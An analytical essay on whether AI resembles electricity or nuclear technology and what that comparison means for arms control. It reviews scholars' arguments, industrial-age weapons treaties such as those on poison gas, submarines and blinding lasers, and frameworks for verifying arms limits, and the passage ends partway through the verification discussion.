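# AI as an enabling technology like electricity, and what that means for arms control

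## The claim that AI is an enabler and not a weapon

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people otherwise need intelligence, such as recognizing a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Armed forces, hospitals, banks and farms all use it. Scholars, executives and officials disagree about which older technology it most resembles. Some compare it with electricity or the internal combustion engine, which became part of nearly every other machine, and others with nuclear technology, whose most dangerous forms a few states have largely kept to themselves since 1945. The choice matters for arms control because a technology with many civilian uses looks much harder to restrict than plutonium. Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared AI with electricity in 2018. He ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging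 capabilities from 2022 to 2024 and later drew a conclusion about arms control from the comparison.

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses in most sectors, and yields its full benefits only when other technologies change around it. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Every general-purpose technology is dual use, but some dual-use technologies are too narrow to be general purpose. Enriched uranium, for example, fuels power stations and bombs but has few other uses. Arms control means agreements among states, binding or not, that limit the development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Non-proliferation is the kind of arms control that tries to stop a technology, or its key inputs, from spreading to more states. It depends on the technology or input being excludable, meaning that those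 who have it can withhold it from others. Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it.

### Ng's comparison with electricity

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared AI with electricity in a talk at Stanford's business school on January 25, 2017. According to Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, he said that electric machines had replaced steam-powered ones about a century earlier and transformed transport, manufacturing, agriculture and health care. He expected AI to do the same to almost every industry, except probably hairdressing. His claim was about business, and Lynch (2017), who covered the talk for the school, reports that he brought up killer robots only to dismiss them, saying that worrying about them was a little like worrying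 about overpopulation on Mars.

Ng said in the talk that leading research groups published most of their results, which made algorithms hard to keep secret, and that the scarce resources in AI were data and talent. He did not list computing hardware, although much of the later dispute over whether anyone can withhold AI from others is about chips.

Ng later used the comparison in arguments about regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of large AI models liable for some of the harm that other people did with them. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Ng objected that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. His example was the electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Lawmakers can sensibly set rules for the blender, but the motor's maker cannot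 guarantee what a buyer will build with it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

Ng extended the example in his *Written Statement* to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, where he argued against proposals that treat the amount of computation behind a model as a measure of its danger. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But either can power an armed drone, so in his view governments should regulate weapons rather than motors.

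That rule leaves a good deal of room for arms control. In his letter *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng accepted that regulators who look at applications might "even ban classes of applications, like certain types of munitions."

### Horowitz's article of 2018

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, extended the comparison from business to war. He sorted technologies by their use. The telegraph and telephone are for communication, railroads and bicycles are for transportation, and missiles and bullets are munitions, which exist to damage a target. Enabling technologies, such as electricity, have no single purpose and go into many of the others. Horowitz put AI in this last group, called it "the ultimate enabler," and cited Ng, although talk in defense circles at the time sometimes made AI sound like a munition.

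He supported the classification with military uses that have little in common. AI can steer a tank or a drone without a human driver. It can interpret information, as in Project Maven, a US military program for analyzing drone video. Several AI systems working together might help commanders run a battle. Maven supports the classification best because its algorithm performs the same task, rapid image identification, that photo software performs when it tags vacation pictures.

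Horowitz's main question was how AI would affect the balance of power, and he approached it with adoption capacity theory, which he had developed in earlier work. According to the theory, how fast a military innovation spreads and who gains from it depend on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganize to use it. Cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Reorganization is hardest when an innovation disrupts what a force sees as its central task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. The aircraft carrier shows why organization matters. The British navy invented it in 1918 but, committed to the battleship, valued it mainly for launching planes to act as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and US navies used it as a mobile airfield, which changed naval warfare.

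AI is hard to place in this scheme. A trained algorithm is software, so it spreads easily, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. But training requires a lot of hardware. In 2018 Horowitz could not tell whether that hardware would become cheap enough for most countries, or whether the most important military uses would grow out of commercial products, so he described two possible futures.

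In one of them, commercial AI drives military AI. Companies seeking profit copy one another across borders, and some give their tools away, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore might lead or follow close behind. Many armed forces would then get AI quickly, and the first-mover advantage, the lasting edge a state gains by adopting a technology first, would shrink. Horowitz thought this would look more like the late nineteenth-century rivalry over steel, chemicals and electricity than the space race, which two governments ran. Skill in using the technology would matter more than having it. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and airplanes, and Germany won the Battle of France with a better idea of how to combine them.

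In the other future, the uses that matter most have no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's example is software that coordinates a whole military operation at machine speed. Image recognition does have a civilian counterpart, but military versions might need protection against hacking and deception that commercial buyers would not pay for. Other states would have to steal such systems or work out how to imitate them, so the systems would be excludable and early adopters would keep their lead for longer. High computing costs could have a similar effect by pricing out all but the richest states. Competition would then stay among the leading military powers, such as the United States, China and Russia.

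Horowitz treats AI as an enabler in both of the two futures and does not choose between them, which limits what we can conclude from calling AI an enabler. By his account, a general-purpose technology can still lead to military systems that their owners can withhold from others.

The article's scope is also narrower than its reputation might suggest. Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and set general systems aside because experts disagreed widely about when they would arrive. The leading models of 2026 are not narrow in that sense. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the same model can produce a lawyer's brief, a phishing campaign and help with designing a protein within a single day. This generality strengthens the comparison with electricity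 in one respect, since a single model now does work that once took many programs. It also weakens the comparison, because a model, unlike an electric motor, can plan the attack in which someone uses it.

The main text also contains no argument about arms control. Horowitz comes closest when he remarks that rivals' progress in AI is harder to measure than the construction of an aircraft carrier, which leads states to assume the worst of one another. In a one-sentence endnote to that passage, he adds that the resulting security dilemma would make arms control more difficult. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself frighten others into doing the same. A pure weapon can create one as easily as an enabler can, so even the endnote's point does not depend on comparing AI to electricity.

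### The 2025 case against an "IAEA for AI"

The arms-control argument came seven years later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI had pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for governing AI. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replied in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways.

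The first difference is that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn expect most uses of AI to be commercial, or military without being weapons, such as tools that help officers make decisions. They say the risk that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction deserves serious attention, though in mid-2025 they were unsure whether the risk was real or hypothetical. They add that more physics PhDs would also help a weapons program, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees like weapons.

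Another consideration is excludability, or how easily others can be kept from getting a technology. A nuclear chain reaction requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run models. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that the supply is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. They doubt that this will last. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms can partly substitute for better hardware. A trained model is also software, and many developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

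The last difference is in strategic value. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position. Horowitz and Kahn call this value binary. They argue that the value of AI is continuous, like that of machine guns or aircraft carriers, in that it rises with performance and merely having an old version changes little.

Their main conclusion rests on excludability. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials," and a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Since AI has no such input, they expect a non-proliferation regime for AI to fail. They think export controls can still slow the spread of AI, giving the controlling state time it may use to extend its lead, but cannot stop the spread altogether.

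They would adapt existing institutions rather than create an IAEA for AI. Their models are the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which they value for promoting the coordinated and safe use of capabilities that are already widespread. They concede that a breakthrough in superintelligence could still make AI's effect binary by giving its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. But they call superintelligence ambiguous and unproven, and note that AI has strategic value well before that point.

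In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz again called AI a general-purpose technology and said that every military system might contain some of it within a decade. He also said he had long doubted that verifiable arms control was possible for AI in nuclear command systems, because states will not let foreigners inspect their software.

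### Whether the conclusion follows

Horowitz and Kahn end by saying that AI is not a weapon at all, but that alone settles very little. Enriched uranium is not a weapon either, and they say themselves that splitting the atom is not inherently one. States control uranium because it is scarce and bombs need it. Their argument depends on excludability, so a reader who accepted the label "enabler" but thought chips would stay scarce for twenty years could reasonably reject their conclusion.

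States can still limit an enabler's applications and its inputs. Ng's banned munitions fall under applications. Governments could outlaw a type of AI-guided weapon, or forbid anyone to hand a nuclear launch decision to software, without restricting the models that hospitals use. But compliance would be hard to verify. Horowitz noted in 2018 that a Reaper drone controlled by an algorithm would look the same from outside as one with a remote human pilot.

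Inputs are where the enabler argument gets into difficulty with its own supporters. Dodge and Hochberg push it further than Horowitz does. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and treaties can cap, and they say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be put under ceilings. Yet they also want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise, and they cite estimates that these chokepoints will last another five to ten years. (The authors disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas in one author's conversation with it.)

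Their two positions are consistent, because a treaty requires a rival's consent and trust in its promises, and denying the rival chips requires neither. But they cannot also maintain that AI is too general to control if a coalition can withhold one of its inputs for a decade. Their deeper objection is that China would cheat, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. Both precedents concern limits on weapons, nuclear ones in the Soviet case, so the objection would apply just as well if AI were a weapon.

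Because AI's value is continuous, a control that leaves a rival a year behind has achieved something even though the rival still has AI. If an embargo on nuclear material fails once, the new nuclear state has most of what it wanted. Leaks are not decisive proof against control. One reader who commented on the essay, and who said he had worked on non-proliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s, pointed out that nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Smuggled chips show that compute is harder to withhold than plutonium, but they don't show that withholding it is impossible. However, a technology that improves by degrees has no obvious threshold that would alarm every government at once, and Horowitz and Kahn credit the nuclear regime to a unique global consensus about the danger.

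Generality matters chiefly because controls on a general technology also restrict its beneficial uses. A law that kept motors out of guided bombs by making motors scarce would also, as Ng says, deprive people of dialysis machines. This is a reason to limit particular uses, or a small class of the most powerful hardware, but not a reason to think the technology harmless. OpenAI argues that general-purpose advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Its examples include the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that let European navies reach nations previously safe from them.

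### The case for the nuclear comparison

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the opposing view. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They are aware of the comparison with electricity but find nuclear, chemical and biological technology more instructive. They fear that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology will spread to people who want to cause a catastrophe, and that one state will gain dominance through superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think governments should guard AI chips as they do uranium.

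In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain the reasoning behind the second fear. Once AI can do AI research without human help, it can design its own successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. A state that started one could move from a slight lead to superintelligence and then invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps fast enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not rely on assurances that it would not do so, and would therefore threaten to sabotage the project beforehand. Sabotage would be feasible because the data centers are enormous and hard to hide, and most laboratories have weak security. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If they are right, the value of AI is no longer continuous at the highest levels of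 capability, so the third of Horowitz and Kahn's differences does not hold there, where the stakes are highest.

Some objections to the nuclear comparison miss this argument. In his Senate testimony, Ng criticized one widely reported statement for likening AI to nuclear weapons without credible reasons. He said that AI helps people make decisions, while nuclear weapons destroy cities. This is fair for most AI in use, but Hendrycks and his colleagues are concerned with a system that does not yet exist. Horowitz addressed their argument more directly in 2018, when he wrote that general AI was unlikely to arrive so abruptly, or with so large a lead, that one country could secure its position before others caught up. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) likewise expects artificial general intelligence to follow the path of earlier non-kinetic technologies, which do not work by physical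 force, and looks for lessons in how states tried to control other information technologies.

The most direct reply comes from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could make a gap of months unbridgeable. They also call the nuclear parallel "pedagogical" and rest their case on features of AI itself, so showing that AI is unlike a bomb does not refute them. Their case is weaker on timing, because the first state would win outright only if its recursion were too fast for competitors to catch up. Yet when critics object that a recursion would be over before anyone could react, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which leaves rivals time to intervene. A recursion of several months might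 be slow enough for rivals to intervene and still too fast for them to catch up. One that took several years would give rivals time for sabotage, but also time to start their own.

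## What electricity and industrial-age weapons treaties show

People who compare AI with electricity seldom ask how electricity changed armed forces. In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at DeepMind, traced the military uses of electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They drew on engineers' trade journals, officers' writings and the files of a British tribunal that heard appeals against conscription. For contrast, they looked at the submarine, which reached navies in the same period and also changed warfare but had very few civilian uses. If a country did well with submarines but badly with electricity, its military culture or the rivalries of the time could not easily explain the difference, since they would have affected both.

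### How armed forces took up electricity

Ding and Dafoe expected a general-purpose technology to change armed forces broadly and slowly, partly through the factories that supply them. They call this a general-purpose military transformation.

Armies and navies used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing gear for guns. This breadth surprised people at the time, who were expecting a weapon. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s predicted electric shocks on the battlefield and rays of destruction, though the rays never came, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. On the dreadnought, the new battleship of the years before 1914, electrical range finders and communications let officers direct the heavy guns centrally and hit targets at long range. Armed forces also began to fight over radio, and in 1904 the Russians jammed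 the signals of Japanese battleships.

Electricity's effect on industry was less visible. Once each machine in a factory had its own electric motor, managers could standardize the work and produce in bulk. American industry built more than 250,000 planes during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. A list of electrical weapons would leave out electricity's contribution to that output.

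All of this took decades. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the Royal Navy had radio sets by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard their own ships.

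Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. This forecast is much less well supported than the history behind it, because it applies one technology's schedule to another, and they also cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did.

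Because an enabling technology has many uses, and the important ones take time to emerge, treaty drafters must choose which uses to limit before they know which will matter. For example, a diplomat trying to ban electrical weapons in 1896 would probably have banned ray weapons and overlooked radio.

### Britain, Russia and the gap between them

Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. This lag hurt its army at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could learn their marching orders.

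The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this. It sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidized domestic firms, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But the country had few other groups like its mine specialists. Russia kept closer to Britain in building and using submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in all, and Russia's Bars-class boats sank eight in 1916 and 1917.

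The contrast supports Ding and Dafoe's theory but does not prove it. It involves only two countries, and the number of sinkings depends partly on how many targets came within range. The two technologies were also linked, since Russia relied on Germany for the diesel-electric engines that gave its submarines stronger propulsion.

Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz, who thought in 2018 that commercially driven AI might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. They argue that to electrify, an army needs not only dynamos but also electricians, suppliers and power stations, most of which serve civilians. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also had to abandon its preference for direct current in coastal forts because commercial utilities had settled on alternating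 current. A general-purpose technology can therefore reinforce existing gaps if the strongest armed forces belong to the countries with the strongest civilian industry.

Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz less than it seems. He also described a future in which early adopters keep their lead, and they acknowledge his warning about computing costs. But they dispute his expectation that AI's commercial origins would make competition more even.

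The following is an inference from the work of Ding and Dafoe, who do not discuss arms control. A leading state that expects its industry to turn AI into a lasting military advantage has little reason to accept broad limits on it. The states that would gain most from such limits are behind and have less to offer in exchange. This applies to AI as a whole, and a leader might still be glad to give up a particular use that threatened it more than its rivals.

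Russia's experience also bears on whether states can withhold a general-purpose technology from one another. Russian electrical firms bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad. When the war cut off these imports, Russian industry could not make replacements, even with help from the committee that organized war production. This shows that a general-purpose technology can depend on parts that only a few countries make. However, nobody had planned the cutoff as arms control, and it did not stop Russian electrification for good.

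### Why some weapons treaties last

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023), who both worked on the subject at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accept Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity and examine what states managed to restrict in the industrial age. They conclude that a regime to "bottle up" AI would probably fail but that states might limit some of its military uses.

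"Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control" (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that the success or failure of arms control depends on its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which covers cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have largely given up only the chemical ones, because nuclear weapons have much greater military value. Feasibility depends on whether states know exactly what they have agreed to, can comply, and can verify one another's compliance, and on how many states must take part.

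Fear of retaliation in kind sustains most agreements in wartime. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led the other to violate the rules too. They also find that whether an agreement is legally binding matters little.

The framework was developed from the same cases it explains, so its fit with them proves little. It also relies on military value, which governments often misjudge until they have used a weapon in war. It is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a proposed treaty than as a way to predict what will happen to it.

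Between 1868 and 1938 the leading powers held arms control talks in 18 different years. They reached agreements on exploding and expanding bullets, poison gas, weapons dropped from the air, submarines and warships. These agreements restricted particular weapons or ways of using them, and none was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to a pledge of "no industrialization." Such a pledge would have been impractical, and would have left it unclear whether an army could move troops by civilian railway. Some of the treaty limits lasted. The ban on exploding bullets has largely held, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier and longer version of Lamberth and Scharre's study.

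Nobody tried to withhold electricity or chemistry by treaty, so the period offers no evidence on whether that would have worked, but it offers a good deal on limits on applications, including how they fail.

### Poison gas

Parties to the 1899 Hague *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases." The agreement applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed if a non-party joined the war. The UK did not accede until August 1907.

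On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened storage cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the opposing trenches. Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, puts the amount at 150 tonnes. Lamberth and Scharre call the attack technically allowable because cylinders are not projectiles. That is open to dispute, since a separate article of the Hague Regulations prohibited poison in general, as the notes to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* point out. Vec, in *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law*, describes the political and legal debate after Ypres over how the old rules on poison applied to the new weapon.

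The loophole was less important than its fame suggests. According to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, French troops fired tear-gas grenades from their rifles in August 1914, and the Germans fired shells filled with irritants that October. After Ypres, armies moved away from cylinders because cylinders depended on the wind, and artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas used in the war. Armies therefore went on to use the kind of weapon that the declaration described. Better wording might have embarrassed Germany in 1915, but it is unlikely to have stopped the gas war.

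Lamberth and Scharre's framework offers a better explanation. Nobody knew before the war how useful gas would be, and Germany hoped it would break the deadlock at the front. Germany also stayed ahead of the other powers in developing new gases, according to 1914-1918-online, which fits the inference that a state with an industrial lead sees little reason for restraint. But the lead did not protect Germany from retaliation. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months after Ypres, and Germany suffered an estimated 107,000 gas casualties during the war.

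The Geneva Protocol of 1925 replaced an earlier, narrower rule with a simple ban on using poison gas in war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union said they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke it. In the Second World War, Germany killed people with gas on a huge scale but, as CNAS notes, never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas.

Britain came close to using gas in the Second World War. Schmidt's *Preparing for Poison Warfare* describes how Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to study drenching Germany with gas, and called it absurd to worry about the morality of doing so. They advised against it because they expected Germany to retaliate at once, mainly against London, and doubted that the British public would put up with it. By then Britain had produced more than 40,000 tons of mustard gas during the war. The Geneva Protocol had not stopped countries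 from acquiring chemical weapons, and those stockpiles were part of the reason countries refrained from using them.

### Submarines and bombers

Naval law required a warship to make sure a merchant ship's crew and passengers were safe before sinking it. Germany at first tried to follow this rule with its submarines in the First World War. But a submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, and even a lightly armed merchant ship can sink it.

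Governments responded by restating the rule. The treaty they signed at Washington in 1922, in the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, made no exception for submarines and required any that could not comply to leave the merchant ship alone. The London treaty of 1930 added that lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless the weather was fair enough and land or another ship was near. Hansard (1935), the record of British parliamentary debates, includes an assurance that Germany had agreed never to resume unrestricted submarine warfare. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* shows that Germany formally accepted the rules in November 1936. By July 1938, according to Hansard (1938), 48 countries had signed or acceded.

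The agreement collapsed even though its rule was clear, nearly every naval power had accepted it, and survivors could report violations. Germany had written the limits into its own prewar regulations, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. The agreement failed because following the rule could get a submarine crew killed. Britain armed merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced in October 1939 that the ships had orders to ram submarines.

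The Nuremberg tribunal declined to find Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, according to the text of the judgment on PHDN, a history website. It did find that he had violated the rules on rescue, which required a commander who could not rescue a crew to let the ship go. But the tribunal also mentioned a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and unrestricted submarine warfare by the United States in the Pacific.

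Early rules for bombing rested on a different mistake, a failure to foresee how poorly any city could defend itself against bombers. In 1899 the powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature," but only for five years (Chest of Books, *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*). The Hague Convention of 1907 then prohibited bombarding "undefended" cities, a distinction that gave civilians little protection because defended cities were vulnerable too.

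Germany and Britain nonetheless began the Second World War by sparing each other's cities. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Hitler held back because he feared that Britain would reply in kind. Then in August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and neither side tried restraint again. The threat of retaliation later helped to deter the use of gas, but in this case retaliation turned a navigation error into a campaign against cities. A rule is hard to keep when a bomber crew can break it by accident and each side treats the other's violation as permission for its own.

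CNAS suggests that outright bans on military aircraft and submarines might have fared better than rules about their use. Outright bans have a better record, but that may be because states accept them mainly for weapons they can do without. It is hard to imagine the great powers of the 1930s giving up military aircraft.

### Blinding lasers

Because lasers have many legitimate uses on and off the battlefield, the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of only those laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban applies even if the weapon has other uses in combat. It sets no limit on a laser's power, so an engineer cannot evade it by adjusting a specification.

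The gas declaration of 1899 also referred to a weapon's purpose. But it covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, which left room to argue that a shell with a second purpose was legal. The laser protocol does not specify a method of delivery, and it explicitly includes weapons with several functions.

The blinding laser protocol took effect on July 30, 1998. States had not outlawed a weapon before its deployment in battle since 1868, according to a Red Cross statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). vLex's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties. Lamberth and Scharre judge the ban a success so far.

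The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons succeeded partly because it required little of governments. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that a US delegate opposed any such ban in January 1995 because he thought it would interfere with legitimate military lasers. The protocol governments adopted nine months later did not restrict those lasers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it also allows for accidental blinding, though parties must take all feasible precautions against it. Armies may still use "dazzlers," which serve much of the same purpose by blinding people temporarily.

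The ban on blinding lasers has limited value as a precedent. CNAS draws on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who considers it a poor model for a ban on autonomous weapons. CNAS also suspects that if lasers built for other purposes began to blind soldiers in a future war, armies would soon start using lasers to blind soldiers deliberately.

### From machines to software

The history shows that states can regulate an application of a general-purpose technology without regulating the technology itself. Diplomats could easily define a submarine, and they could restrict how navies used it without restricting merchant shipping. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the rules' failures to how the weapons worked in combat. If air defenses had been stronger, or merchant ships weaker, the rules might have held.

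The cases are much weaker evidence of how arms control would work for software. Any soldier can understand a ban on gas, but experts disagree about what counts as AI. A permitted weapon might also differ from a forbidden one only in its code, which a government could change after the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre propose several ways around this, from continuous monitoring to controls on chips, but the treaties of 1868 to 1938 provide no evidence about whether they would work.

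The laser protocol's method may not be easy to apply to AI either. A ban on weapons "specifically designed" for some purpose could cover a drone built to hunt people without human control. But it fits a general AI model badly, because the model's developers may not have designed it for any particular military task. Lamberth and Scharre point out that such models can have dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, simply because they are generally capable.

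Violations would also be harder to notice. Soldiers at Ypres could see the gas coming, and survivors of a torpedoed ship could testify that nobody had warned them. If an army used a banned AI program to choose its targets, its enemy would see only the strikes, which human officers could also have ordered.

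## How well AI can be monitored compared with other technologies

Countries can often tell when an enemy uses a forbidden weapon against them. Checking a limit on building weapons is harder, because the evidence lies in another country's factories, bases and laboratories. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering the United States three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors needed to visit suspicious sites, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that anyone designing limits on AI should study the episode.

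### Detecting cheats without disclosing secrets

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines the same trade-off. An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to detect cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Almost every technology is dual use, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe therefore compare technologies on two dimensions.

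Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development, and patterns of deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state can hide a weapons program inside a civilian one, and its rivals need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to find it.

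Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe adapt the idea from economists' work on general-purpose technologies. High integration makes inspections riskier for the inspected country. If two countries agreed to limit armed drones, for example, inspectors could find weak points in unarmed drones built from the same parts, notice other equipment at the same base, and learn how a commercial factory makes its power systems.

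### The record of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe examined every technology that, by their definition, states have used as a weapon or a platform for weapons since the industrial revolution. They found 24. Five of these changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

| Group | Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Agreement record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | 2 | Agreements in both |
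| Detection problem | Low | Low | 6 | Agreements in 3 |
| Disclosure problem | High | High | 16 | Agreements in all 16, though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries |
| Dead zone | Low | High | 5 | Agreement in 1, without verification |

Nuclear technology shows how states can overcome a detection problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so IAEA inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

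Warships pose the opposite problem. Inspectors in a shipyard could learn about many vessels the treaty didn't cover, but big guns and heavy armor make a battleship easy to recognize. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore limited tonnage without providing for inspections, and governments relied on their own intelligence to check compliance.

Long-range missiles became easier to monitor as they and space rockets grew more different. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect both missile sites and space launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities for both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still stood on well-known launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.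 Vaynman and Volpe point out that US intelligence analysts attributed their new confidence to the differences between the rockets, though other scholars credit better spy satellites.

Limits on weapons in space became harder to verify as satellites developed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, had no verification provisions because US officials thought they could recognize an armed Soviet satellite. During the 1970s, spacecraft became more maneuverable and armed forces came to rely on them for much more. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose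 enough about American space systems to create "an unacceptable risk."

These two cases are the best evidence for the theory. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Hostility between the two governments cannot easily explain why they reached agreement on only one of these technologies.

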